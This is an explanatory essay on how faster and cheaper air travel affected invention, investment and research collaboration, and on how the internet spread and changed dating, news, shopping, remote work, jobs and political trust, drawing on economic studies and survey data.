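They tracked ideas through patent citations, the references in a patent to earlier inventions. For each pair of company research sites, they compared changes in citations with changes in travel time. This is close to a natural experiment because federal regulation made it hard for airlines to redraw their networks around places where research was growing. About 90% of the fall in travel time came from faster aircraft and 10% from new routes. The results barely changed when they kept the 1951 routes fixed and assumed that every route used the average aircraft of each year.

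Pauly and Stipanicic conclude in *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* that shorter journeys raised citations by 2.4% on average and by 6.9% between places more than 2,000 km apart. The 6.9% increase is about a third of the growth in citations over those distances. A newer abstract of the paper puts that share at 30%.

They then estimated whether better access to ideas led to more inventions. Their measure of a city's access adds up the patents held in every other city, giving less weight to those that take longer to reach:

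access of city i = sum over all cities j of (patents in j) × (travel time from i to j)^β

Better access from air travel raised the number of new patents by an estimated 3.5% a year, about four-fifths of the actual growth. By the same estimate, it accounts for 35% of the gap in growth between the South and West, where patenting grew faster, and the older industrial regions.

The four-fifths figure is much less convincing than the result for citations. Growth of 3.5% a year for 15 years adds up to 68%, yet the estimates for citations suggest that access rose by less than a tenth in most places. The calculation also relies on comparing research sites with one another, which can show that better-connected sites filed more patents than others, but not whether the national total rose by as much. Some of the extra patents in California may have come from research that companies would otherwise have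 done in New Jersey.

The first American coast-to-coast jet service began in January 1959, and the patent data end in 1968, so the effect appeared within about ten years. The data can't date it more exactly because the timetables are five years apart and faster propeller planes account for some of the early change.

Bai, Jin and Zhou (2023), in *Proximity and Knowledge Spillovers*, studied new airline routes after deregulation and found a smaller effect in the same direction. A 20% shorter journey raised citations between cities by 0.5%, while Pauly and Stipanicic's average implies about 1.5% for the same cut. The effect may be smaller because cheaper phone calls and email made meetings less important for passing on ideas, but the two studies also differ in method.

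### The 6,000-mile threshold

Cities with many long-haul flights tend to grow faster, but airlines also add flights to cities that are growing. In *Long-Range Growth*, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2016) separated the two effects using limits on pilots' flying time. American regulations allowed a two-pilot crew to fly for at most 12 hours in any 24, and many other countries had similar limits. Longer flights needed extra crew and somewhere for them to sleep. A plane covers about 6,000 miles in 12 hours, so a route slightly longer than that cost much more to run than one slightly shorter.

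Whether two cities were just under or just over 6,000 miles apart mattered little until Boeing introduced the 747-400 in 1989 and Airbus followed with the A330 and A340 in 1993–94. These planes made long routes more profitable. Shanghai, which is 5,650 miles from Milan and 6,350 from Madrid, had a non-stop flight to Milan from 2003 but none to Madrid before 2016. Among some 335,000 pairs of cities, those just under 6,000 miles apart were 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a weekly flight in 2014 than those just over, a large gap given that only about 1% of all pairs had one.

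For each of 819 cities, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott calculated what share of the cities 5,500 to 6,500 miles away were less than 6,000 miles away. This share is close to random. It was high for Shanghai and low for Jakarta. The researchers used satellite images of lights at night to measure economic activity within 100 miles of each airport.

Places with a lucky share were no brighter than others in 1992 but clearly brighter by 2010, so the effect took between 3 and 21 years to appear after the 747-400 entered service. News reports of business deals between distant cities show no jump at 6,000 miles before 2000 and a clear one afterwards, so much of the effect probably took a decade or more.

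The likely reason is that investors could visit more easily. Pairs of cities just under the threshold had many more companies in one city with a majority owner in the other. About three-quarters of the extra ownership links ran from the richer country to the poorer one, mostly from high-income to middle-income countries. The poorest cities gained nothing, because airlines did not add flights to them even when they were well located. Vientiane, the capital of Laos, had an excellent share but few new connections.

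Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott argue that the growth was new activity. Places 100 to 500 miles from a lucky airport did not become dimmer at night, as they would have if businesses had simply moved towards it. Population near the airport did not rise either. But this test covers only places around an airport that are in the same country as it. If a European company built a factory near Shanghai instead of Jakarta, Shanghai would grow, but the world economy as a whole might not.

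The size of the effect is also uncertain. One part of the paper estimates that extra connections explain 6% of the growth in lights in the median place, and another part estimates 3%. Leaving China out cuts the estimated effect of each connection by over 40%. The lottery predicts actual flights only weakly, with a test statistic of about 6 where economists usually look for at least 10. Tests that allow for this still find an effect, but the weak prediction makes its size hard to estimate precisely.

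Research on shorter routes also suggests that flights help cities grow. *Airports and Urban Growth* (Blonigen and Cristea, 2012) used the sudden changes in service after American airline deregulation in 1978 and found that more air traffic raised growth in a sample of almost 300 metropolitan areas.

### Cheap fares and joint research

Lower fares can change who works together even when journeys get no faster. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) studied how chemistry research changed when Southwest Airlines, the largest American low-cost carrier, started flying between two cities. Its arrival lowered average fares on a route by 17–19% and raised passenger numbers by more than half, with almost no change in the number of stops.

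One study followed 758 pairs of chemists at different universities who wrote at least one paper together and whose cities gained a Southwest Airlines route between 1994 and 2011. It compared the number of joint papers by each pair before and after the route opened, using pairs whose route had not yet opened as a control. Joint papers rose by about 66%, with a range of 30% to 110%. Before the routes opened, there was around one joint paper a year for every nine pairs, so the rise was roughly one extra paper a year for every 15 pairs.

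The effect began in the year the route opened and grew over the next five. There was no rise in the year before, which suggests that Southwest wasn't just adding routes where universities were already growing. Routes that the airline dropped within two years had no effect, and neither did randomly assigned opening dates. The quick response is plausible because chemistry journals often publish papers within a year of receiving them. Mathematicians, who don't need shared equipment, also coauthored about 28% more.

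Some of the new long-distance work replaced work with local colleagues. When both members of a pair were more productive than their departments' average, the papers they wrote with less productive local colleagues fell by about half. But papers with local colleagues rose by about 10% overall, so most of the long-distance work was probably additional. The gains went mainly to productive scientists in weaker departments. Pairs that included a woman showed no increase, and Catalini and colleagues suggest that women may have had less freedom to travel.

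### How flying reaches people who stay at home

In science and business, a few trips can affect many people. A chemist who flies to another laboratory twice a year may help produce a drug that thousands of people take every day. A few visits by an investor can lead to a factory with hundreds of workers, most of whom may never fly. These effects are hard to see in passenger surveys, and business trips make up only about a tenth of international tourist arrivals.

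Migration changed more slowly than tourism. In 1959, when planes had already overtaken ships on the Atlantic, 51% of people arriving in New Zealand still came by sea. Papers Past's *Increase In Air Travel, Drop In Sea Figures* attributes this to the number of immigrants whose passage the government subsidised. A migrant makes the journey once, often with a household's luggage, so speed probably mattered less than cost. Flying may matter more after the move, because it makes visits home possible. More than a quarter of international arrivals are people visiting friends or relatives, or travelling for health or religious reasons.

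Air freight took longest to affect daily life and now has the widest daily reach. In 1964 planes carried less than 0.1% of American freight, measured by weight and distance, so Pauly and Stipanicic could treat the jet as changing only how people travelled. Planes still carry under 1% of world trade by weight, but about a third of it by value, according to the airlines' trade association. Much of this cargo is electronics, medicines and fresh food.

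## How the internet spread

The network that grew into the internet carried its first message in October 1969. For the first 20 years or so, almost everyone on it worked at a university, a laboratory or a military site. About half of American adults were online by 2000, and most of that growth came after 1995. In 2026, 97% are online. Worldwide, about three-quarters of people are now online, and most of the rest live within reach of a mobile network but don't use it.

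### From ARPANET to the web

The Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Defense Department, paid for a network called ARPANET so that researchers could use each other's computers remotely. On 29 October 1969 a student in Los Angeles tried to log in to a machine near Stanford, which crashed after the first two letters. ARPANET used packet switching, which cuts a message into small packets and sends each one separately. This lets many users share a line, whereas a telephone call ties one up for as long as it lasts. Researchers had email by 1971, but the public had no way to connect, and few people had ever used a computer.

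Other organisations built networks with their own technical rules, so computers on different networks often could not communicate. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, a pair of protocols, or shared sets of rules, that Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn had begun to design ten years earlier. IP puts a destination address on every packet. TCP numbers the packets, requests any that go missing and puts them back in order. Neither depends on the kind of wire or radio link that carries the packets, so engineers could join a new network to the old ones without rebuilding any of them. For this reason, people often date the internet's invention to 1983. Only about 560 computers were on it that August, and ordinary people would not have noticed the change.

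In 1991 Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva, released the World Wide Web to the public. The web runs on top of the internet. It gives each page an address, sets rules for requesting pages, and provides a simple language for writing pages that link to one another. Before the web, people usually had to know which computer held a document and type commands to fetch it, but now they could follow links. In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software, so anyone could build on it for free.

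Reading the web took some technical skill until a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a graphical browser, in 1993. Mosaic put pictures and text on the same page and soon ran on ordinary Windows and Macintosh computers, so using the web took little more skill than using a mouse. By one count there were 130 websites in June 1993 and 23,500 two years later.

The main long-distance network in the United States belonged to the National Science Foundation, which allowed only research and education traffic on it. Companies had been selling connections to the public since 1989 and had built their own long-distance networks. In April 1995 the foundation shut its network down, and commercial carriers took over the traffic. That year America Online (AOL) and similar services, which had mostly offered their members a closed set of pages and chat rooms, gave them access to the web. Amazon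 opened its online bookshop in July. Ordinary people could now buy a connection and had uses for it, so 1995 is a reasonable date for the internet's first mass-market product.

### Thirty-one years or five

In June 1995, a forerunner of Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 14% of adults were online. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) puts the share at 52% in 2000, the first year of its own series. How long the internet took to reach half of adults depends on which step in its history is counted as the start.

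| Starting event | Year | Years until half of American adults were online |
|---|---|---|
| First ARPANET message | 1969 | 31 |
| Switch to TCP/IP | 1983 | 17 |
| Public release of the web | 1991 | 9 |
| Mosaic browser | 1993 | 7 |
| Commercial opening | 1995 | 5 |

The five-year figure makes the internet's spread look faster than it was, because one adult in seven was already online at the start of that period. The 31-year figure includes two decades when the public could not join. The figure for the car also depends on the starting point, though less so. Cars took about 41 years to reach half of households counting from Benz's carriage, and 18 counting from the Model T.

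The end date is uncertain too. *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001) gives the Census Bureau's count of households, which is lower than Pew's count of adults. The share of households with internet access at home was 18.0% in 1997, 26.2% in December 1998 and 41.5% in August 2000, and it passed half only in about September 2001. A home counted only if somebody used the internet there, so the figures leave out people who went online only at work, at school or in a library. The bureau also asked about individuals, including children as young as three, and found about 44% of them online in August 2000. Half of Americans were therefore online in 2000 or 2001, depending on who is counted. That one-year difference is small for a span of 31 years, but it lengthens a span of five years by a fifth.

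### Why it moved quickly once it opened

More than nine in ten American households already had a telephone, and a modem could send data over the same line. The share of households with a computer rose from 8% in 1984 to 37% in 1997, 42% in 1998 and 51% in August 2000. Together with the figures for internet access, these imply that about half of the homes with a computer were online in 1997 and about four-fifths were three years later.

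Between those two surveys, the share of homes online rose by 23.5 percentage points, while the share with a computer rose by only about 14. So at least 9 points of the rise in homes online came from homes that already had a computer in 1997. The true figure is probably higher, though some families must have bought their first computer to go online. The internet's quick start depended on the much slower spread of home computers, which took 16 years to go from 8% of households to half.

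Evidence from France suggests that people wanted online services before 1995 but were held back by the cost of a computer. From the early 1980s, the state telephone company gave away a small terminal called Minitel, which people used to look up telephone numbers, book train tickets and shop. There were more than 6 million terminals by the early 1990s, when almost no household anywhere used the internet.

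Providers also moved from hourly to flat prices. In 1996 AOL, the largest American provider, charged $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each hour after that. Someone who went online for half an hour every evening used 15 hours a month and paid $39.45. In December 1996 AOL followed smaller rivals and offered unlimited use for $19.95 a month. Members stayed online so much longer that others could not connect, and the company had to offer refunds. Flat prices worked in the United States because most households paid nothing extra for local calls, and because federal regulators had exempted online services from the per-minute fees that long-distance telephone companies paid.

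The refunds are good evidence that flat prices led people to spend more time online. It is less clear how many new users flat prices brought in. Sweden and Norway had at least as large a share of people online as the United States in 2000, according to international figures, although their telephone companies charged for local calls by the minute. France, which also charged by the minute, was far behind. These countries also differed in computer ownership, language and income, so the price of a call can't by itself explain why some had more people online than others.

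The third reason is that each new user made the internet more useful to the others. In mid-1995 the chance that two American adults picked at random were both online was about 2% (0.14 × 0.14). By 2000 it was 27%. This made email much more useful and gave businesses more reason to put up websites, which in turn gave people another reason to connect. The calculation understates how useful email was to early users, because they mostly wrote to colleagues and friends who were also online. The telephone also became more useful with each new user, yet it took some 70 years to reach half of American homes. Network effects speed up a technology's spread once many people have it, but they can slow it at the start, when there is hardly anyone to contact.

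### The last half of adults

Growth slowed soon after half of American adults were online. The share online rose from 14% in mid-1995 to 52% in 2000. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% has a growth rate of about 0.38 a year and reaches 90% in about 2006. The actual share was 71% in 2006 and eventually reached 90% in 2019, 13 years later than on the curve.

The delay came mainly from older, poorer and rural people, as the Pew figures for each group show.

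| Group | Online in 2000 | First year with half online | Online in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 2000 | 97% |
| Aged 18–29 | 70% | before 2000 | 99% |
| Rural residents | 42% | 2003 | 95% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 34% | 2006 | 91% |
| Aged 65 and over | 14% | 2012 | 89% |

Older people caught up partly because younger users grew old. Someone who is 65 in 2026 was about 39 in 2000, when 61% of people aged 30 to 49 were already online. Part of the rise may also come from a change of method. The share of over-65s online jumped from 75% in 2021 to 88% in 2023, just as Pew switched from telephone polls to web and postal surveys. The income figures, by contrast, understate how far poorer people caught up. Pew does not adjust its $30,000 line for inflation, and $30,000 in 2000 bought what well over $50,000 buys now, so the group below the line has become smaller and poorer.

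Between 1998 and 2001, the gap in internet use between richer and poorer Americans widened, even though use grew at a faster rate among the poorer group. *A Nation Online*, a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), used a Census survey of about 57,000 households in September 2001. Between December 1998 and that survey, internet use grew by 25% a year among people in households with incomes under $15,000 and by 11% a year among those in households with $75,000 or more. NTIA presents this as faster growth in the lower income brackets. But the share of people online rose from about 14% to 25% in the poorer group and from about 59% to 79% in the richer group, so the gap widened from 45 percentage points to 54. A group that starts from a low level will usually show faster percentage growth, even while it falls further behind.

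### Broadband and smartphones

Most early home users had a dial-up connection, which blocked the telephone while they were online. A song took about ten minutes to download. Broadband cut that to less than half a minute and was always on. Dial-up had needed almost no new construction, but for broadband, cable and telephone companies had to upgrade their lines and exchanges district by district.

According to Pew, 1% of American adults had broadband at home in March 2000 and 51% had it in September 2007, about seven years after half of them were online. Broadband took a little under five years to grow from about 15% of adults in early 2003 to just over half in late 2007, about as long as the internet, which took five years to grow from the same share to just over half.

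Broadband, however, levelled off at a much lower share. It stayed between 59% and 64% from April 2009 to August 2011 and has been between 77% and 80% since 2021. Changes in the wording of Pew's question make the figures from around 2015 to 2018 hard to interpret, but they do not affect the overall pattern.

One reason for the lower ceiling is that some people use a phone instead. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) gives smartphone ownership as 35% of adults in May 2011, 51% in January 2013 and 91% now. Smartphones reached half of adults five and a half years after Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007, so they spread about as fast as the internet did after 1995. They had a similar advantage, because 83% of adults already had a mobile phone of some kind in May 2011, and many were due to replace it within a few years and could choose a smartphone.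 Counting from the first phones with email and a web browser, which went on sale in the 1990s, would add about a decade.

In 2026, 16% of American adults own a smartphone but have no broadband at home, twice the share in 2013. The share is 29% in households with incomes under $30,000 and 7% in those with $100,000 or more. It is also 24% among adults under 30, so money is not the only reason. Another 78% of adults have home broadband, which brings the total to 94%. The other 3% who say they use the internet must do so in some other way, such as on a computer at work or in a library.

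### Two billion people offline

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026, or 76% of the world's population. The share passed half in about 2018 or 2019, nearly two decades after it did in the United States. About 2 billion people are still offline, including small children. The world has more than 600 million people under five, so the share would stay below 100% even if everyone old enough to use the internet did.

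The estimates are approximate because many countries do not survey internet use every year. ITU has just raised its 2025 estimate of internet users from 6.0 to 6.1 billion, a revision half as large as the growth it now reports between 2025 and 2026. ITU (2025) reported a rise from 71% of the world's population in 2024 to 74% in 2025, and the new figures show a smaller rise, to 76% in 2026.

Internet use differs much more between countries than within most of them. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82% of people in cities and 63% in rural areas use it, as do 79% of men and 74% of women.

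Most people who are offline live within range of mobile internet. According to ITU, 97% of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G network, the oldest type fast enough for ordinary web use. The other 3% is about 250 million people. Even if all of them are offline, at least 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline could connect where they live, if they had a suitable device, could pay for data and wanted to.

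GSMA (2026), the trade body of the mobile network operators, gives a larger figure for unused coverage. It counts 3.1 billion people who live within range of a mobile broadband network but do not use mobile internet, and about 3.4 billion non-users in all. This total is higher than ITU's because GSMA counts as users only the people who use mobile internet on their own device, who numbered 4.8 billion at the end of 2025. ITU also counts a child who borrows a parent's phone, or someone who goes online only on a school computer. The three billion people who "remain offline" in GSMA's press release therefore include many who do go online.

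The gap between mobile internet coverage and use is closing slowly by GSMA's measure. About 38% of the world's population, or 3.1 billion people, have coverage but don't use mobile internet, the same share as in the 2024 data from GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). About 160 million people began to use mobile internet in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. Africa has one of the widest gaps, with 92% of people living under a mobile broadband network and 28% using it on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026).

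### Handsets, data and skills

In surveys of low- and middle-income countries, GSMA found that the price of a handset was the biggest barrier to using mobile internet, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest kind of internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44% of their average monthly income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. The share is much lower for whole populations. The median price of such a phone was $54 in 2024, or 15.6% of monthly output per person, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. The price had risen by an eighth since 2020, but incomes had risen faster.

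ITU's figures also suggest that many people lack a phone of any kind. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. Nearly a third of the population there is under 10, so phone owners make up only about 40% of everyone, not far above the 32% who use the internet. Some of those phones can't connect to the internet, and some internet users share a phone, so phone owners and internet users are not exactly the same people.

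GSMA estimates that almost 1.6 billion of the people who have network coverage but don't use it could afford a $30 smartphone, and about 2.2 billion could afford a $20 one. They would not necessarily buy one or use it to go online. GSMA's members are mobile operators, which gain when other companies make phones cheaper, so GSMA has an interest in stressing the price of handsets over the price of their data plans.

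Data may cost poor users more than the phone does. The median price of a monthly mobile data plan has fallen to 1.2% of average income worldwide, ITU reports, but it is 6.1% in the least developed countries, about three times the affordability target of 2%. A phone that costs 76% of a month's income comes to about 3% of income a month over two years, about half the price of the plan. The comparison is rough because the two percentages refer to different groups. But it suggests that the phone is such a barrier partly because buyers have to pay for it all at once, whereas they can buy data in small amounts. Instalments would help with that, as they did for American car buyers in the 1920s.

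The price of data probably has more effect on how much people use the internet than on whether they use it at all. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. Slower networks are part of the reason for this gap, since 5G covers 4% of people in low-income countries and 86% in high-income ones.

Phones are becoming more expensive because data centres for artificial intelligence need large amounts of memory, which has pushed up its price. By GSMA's figures, memory cost at least 3.6 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as it had nine months earlier. Prices of basic smartphones have already risen sharply, and forecasters expect the largest annual fall in smartphone sales on record, mostly among phones that cost under $100. GSMA says that $20 and $30 smartphones are not achievable for now.

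Skills are harder to measure than prices, because surveys mostly rely on what people say is stopping them. Someone who has never owned a smartphone may name the price first and only later find that the menus are hard to read or that little is available in their language. American figures give some idea of how much reasons other than price can matter. In 2012, 46% of Americans aged 65 and over still did not use the internet, although nearly all of them had a telephone line at home and many public libraries offered free access.

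## What the internet changed, and when

Half of American adults were online by 2000, but shopping, news, work and dating changed at different times. By 2005 the web was a common way to meet a partner, while most people who could have worked from home kept commuting until 2020. The table gives one American measure for each part of daily life, and the year by which half of its change so far had happened.

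| Part of daily life | Measure | Starting level | Latest level | Half of the change by | Years after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting a partner | New heterosexual couples who met online | 2% (1995) | 39% (2017) | about 2005 | 5 |
| News | Newspaper advertising revenue | $48.7 billion (2000) | $9.8 billion (2022) | 2009 | 9 |
| Shopping | Online share of retail sales | 0.6% (late 1999) | 16.9% (early 2026) | 2017 | 17 |
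| Work | Paid days worked at home | 0.4% (1965) | 25% (January 2026) | 2020 | 20 |

These midpoints will move if the changes continue. If the online share of retail sales eventually reaches 30%, its midpoint will shift from 2017 to about 2023. The table has no row for time use because time diaries show only small changes in how Americans divide their day.

### Meeting a partner

*Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) draws on two national surveys, from 2009 and 2017, in which nearly 5,500 people wrote about how they met a partner of the other sex. Among couples who met in 1995, 2% met online. The share climbed to about 22% by 2005, stayed there until about 2010 and then rose to 39% for couples who met in 2017. Phone apps account for at least half of the growth after 2010. Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013, the year smartphones reached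 half of American adults.

The telephone had mostly helped people keep in touch with those they already knew, but 89% of the couples in the 2017 survey who met online had been strangers. Between 1995 and 2017, the share of new couples who met through friends fell from 33% to 20%, through family from 15% to 7%, and through work from 19% to 11%. The share who met in bars and restaurants appeared to rise from 19% to 27%, but only because couples who met online often had their first date in one.

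These figures rely on people's memories of how they met, and a couple who met in 1995 and soon separated had little chance of appearing in either survey. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that, in follow-up surveys, how couples met had no measurable effect on whether they stayed together. They also found that people tend to forget the part friends played in how couples met long ago, which would make the decline in introductions by friends look smaller than it was. The low response rate is harder to dismiss, since only about 11% of the people first approached completed the 2017 survey, counting every stage of recruitment.

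The 39% covers only couples who met in 2017. Among everyone in that year's survey who reported a current or past heterosexual partner, about 11% (323 of 2,997) had met that partner online. The share among all couples includes couples who met before the internet, so it will keep rising for decades as newer couples replace them, even if the share among new couples stays the same.

### Newspapers lost advertisers before readers

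Newspaper circulation was falling relative to population long before the internet. The circulation and revenue figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023).

| Year | Weekday copies per 100 people | Advertising revenue ($ billion) | Revenue from readers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 33 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 1984 | 27 | 23.5 | 7.4 |
| 2000 | 20 | 48.7 | 10.5 |
| 2005 | 18 | 49.4 | 10.7 |
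| 2009 | 15 | 27.6 | 10.1 |
| 2015 | 12 | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| 2022 | 6 | 9.8 | 11.6 |

Newspaper advertising revenue peaked in 2005, or in 2000 after adjusting for inflation. Between 2005 and 2009 it fell by 44%, while weekday circulation fell by 14%. The recession of 2008–09 explains some of the drop but probably not most of it. Advertising revenue also fell by 9% in the recession year of 2001, but it had recovered by 2004, whereas it never recovered after 2009. Classified advertisers had moved to free websites such as Craigslist, and other businesses could pay a search engine to show their advertisements only to people looking for what they sold.

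Newspaper publishers were slow to cut newsroom jobs as advertising revenue fell. Based on the yearly changes in Tow Center's *By the Numbers Essential Data on the Newspaper Industry, 2007-2016*, advertising revenue fell by 21% over 2007 and 2008, while newsroom employment fell by only 4%. Newsroom employment then fell by 22% over the next two years. InDepthNH's *Among the Latest Cost-Cutting Moves* cites Pew figures showing that newspaper newsroom jobs fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020.

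Online publishers and broadcasters replaced only about a quarter of the jobs newspapers lost. Employment in all American newsrooms, including radio, television and digital outlets, fell by 26% from about 114,000 over the same period, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. newsroom employment has fallen 26% since 2008*. Newsrooms outside newspapers therefore gained roughly 10,000 jobs.

Readers' habits changed more gradually. In a Pew poll of December 2008, 40% of Americans named the internet as a main source of national and international news, while 35% named newspapers and 70% named television. By the mid-2020s, more than half said they often got news from a phone, computer or tablet, about a third from television, and fewer than one in ten from print.

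Some readers who gave up print still pay for a newspaper. Audited weekday circulation was 20.9 million in 2022, but adding the digital subscribers of the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* raises it to 43.0 million. With them included, circulation has grown since 2019. Most of that growth went to these two national papers, so it did little for local ones.

### Shopping

Amazon opened in 1995, but online sales were only 1.0% of American retail sales in the third quarter of 2000. They reached 5.1% at the end of 2011 and 10.0% at the start of 2019, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), which republishes Census Bureau figures.

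The share took three and a half years to double from 1% to 2%. The next three doublings took five and a half years, seven years and nearly eight years, leaving aside a brief jump in 2020. If the share had followed a single logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, each doubling would have taken about the same time. The figures fit better with a sum of many S-curves, one for each type of goods, with different starting dates and ceilings. Books and music moved online early, furniture and clothes later, and groceries later still.

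In the spring of 2020 the online share of retail sales jumped from 11.9% to 16.3% in one quarter, partly because many shops had closed. A rise of that size had previously taken more than four years. The share then fell to 14.2% by the spring of 2022 and did not pass its 2020 peak until the summer of 2025.

The pandemic may not have changed the long-run path of online shopping. Between the end of 2014 and the end of 2019, the online share grew by 0.92 percentage points a year. Six more years at that pace would have taken it from 11.2% to 16.7%, the actual figure at the end of 2025. A straight line is only one guess at what would have happened without the pandemic, but any estimate close to it implies that the jump brought forward growth that would have happened anyway.

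The Census Bureau revised its e-commerce series in November 2026, which accounts for almost all of the apparent jump in the online share of US retail sales between the second and third quarters. The bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) first put the share at 17.1% for the second quarter. Nordqvist's *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (2026) gives 17.9% for the third quarter on the revised basis. Online sales grew by 1.6% between the two quarters and all retail sales by 1.1%, so the revised share for the second quarter must have been about 17.8%. Online shopping accounted for almost a third of the increase in retail spending since the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

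The 18% online share of retail sales understates how far shopping has changed. Cars and petrol make up about three-tenths of retail sales, and people buy very little of either online. Without them, the online share would be roughly a quarter. The Census Bureau leaves out travel bookings and event tickets, which moved online early and almost completely.

### Working from home

Americans worked 0.4% of their paid days at home in 1965 and about 7% in 2019. The share peaked at just over 60% in spring 2020 and settled at 28% in June 2023. These figures come from *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023), which uses time diaries and, for the years since 2020, surveys of workers. It counts only days when someone worked at least six hours.

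For most office workers, remote work had probably been practical for about ten years before it became common. Barrero and colleagues cite an estimate that, before the pandemic, 37% of American workers had jobs they could do entirely from home. Remote work on today's scale was probably not possible in 2000. Zoom, Teams, Dropbox and Slack did not exist then, and most adults had no broadband at home until 2007.

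Barrero and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to a lack of information. A firm that sent its staff home in 2015 would have learned little about how well remote work could go, because its customers and suppliers were still in their offices. In 2020 firms and their customers and suppliers tried it at the same time. Most American workers later reported being more productive at home than they had expected, and employers planned more remote days for those who had been most pleasantly surprised.

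People who like working from home have a reason to say that it goes well, which weakens this evidence. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a better test, a randomized trial of 1,612 employees at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, some of whom could work at home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third in that group, and performance reviews showed no difference. Before the trial, managers expected home working to lower productivity by 2.6% on average, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1.0%. Their change of mind supports the idea that firms avoided remote work partly because they misjudged it.

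Firms in the same business still differ in how much remote work they offer. In 2022, 45% of Honda's job advertisements for engineers in America allowed some remote work, compared with 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and none at Tesla. In 2019 the share was close to zero at all four.

The shift to working from home has mostly lasted. About 27% of paid days were worked at home in December 2025 and about 25% in January 2026, according to WFH Research (2026), the survey project that Barrero and colleagues run. The two-point drop is probably noise, but both figures are below the 28% of 2023. The share doubled about every 13 years between 1965 and 2019, and at that pace it would be only about 10% now.

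### How people spend their time

The American Time Use Survey, a government survey that asks people to account for a whole day, began in 2003. Americans then had a little over five hours of leisure a day and spent about two and a half of them watching television. Both figures were about the same in the mid-2020s, although many programmes now arrive over the internet. Time spent mainly on socialising fell from about 47 minutes a day to about 35, while time spent on games and leisure on a computer rose from roughly 20 minutes to 35.

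The diaries miss much of what people do on their phones. They record one main activity at a time, so half an hour of messaging in front of the television counts as television. They also began three years after most adults were online, so they may have missed the earliest changes.

An experiment gives a clearer idea of what online time replaces. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to close their accounts for four weeks in late 2018. This freed about an hour a day. The users spent more time offline, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family, rather than moving to other websites. They also knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being.

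### Undersea cables and African jobs

Three natural experiments give better evidence of what the internet itself caused. Each uses a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in places that gained access and subtract the change over the same period in similar places that did not.

Fast undersea cables from Europe reached one African coastal country after another in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, compared people who lived within about 500 metres of a main cable on land with people a little further away, before and after the undersea cable arrived. Using three sets of surveys covering 12 countries, they found that fast internet raised the chance of having a job by about 3% to 13%, depending on the survey. Most of the gain was in skilled occupations, but less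 educated workers gained too. Employment in places further from the cables did not fall, so the jobs had apparently not just moved from there.

David Roodman, who re-examines influential economic studies, disputed these results in a 2024 comment. He found that they largely disappeared when he mapped the survey locations differently. He also saw no technical reason for a 500-metre limit, which is finer than the survey data can support. One of the surveys moves each urban location by up to two kilometres to protect people's privacy.

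The study still has some support, because random errors in location usually hide an effect rather than create one, and three separate surveys gave results in the same direction. But if switching to another reasonable map removes most of the effect, the original estimates are fragile. The study is suggestive evidence that fast internet creates jobs, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

If the effect is real, it came unusually early. Only about one African in ten was online in 2010, so employment would have changed long before most Africans used the internet. This is plausible because a firm can hire people once it has a fast connection, even if its workers don't have one at home.

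### Mobile internet and trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. It compares changes in opinion across 2,232 regions as coverage spread. Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by roughly 6 percentage points. As 3G expanded in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not benefit.

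Mobile operators build first in places that are richer or growing faster, where political opinion may be changing for other reasons. But Guriev and colleagues report that confidence was not already falling before 3G arrived, and that the older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any web pages, had no such effect. They also used lightning strikes to predict 3G coverage, because frequent strikes damage equipment and slow down network building but have no obvious connection with politics. The predicted coverage gave a similar result.

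"3G Internet and Confidence in Government" found that mobile internet reduced confidence in government only where governments did not censor the internet, and reduced it more where they censored newspapers and television. People in regions with 3G also reacted more strongly to corruption scandals. Both findings suggest that people lost confidence because they learned more about their governments. The comparison with countries that censor the internet is weaker evidence, because people there may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government.

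### Facebook and students' mental health

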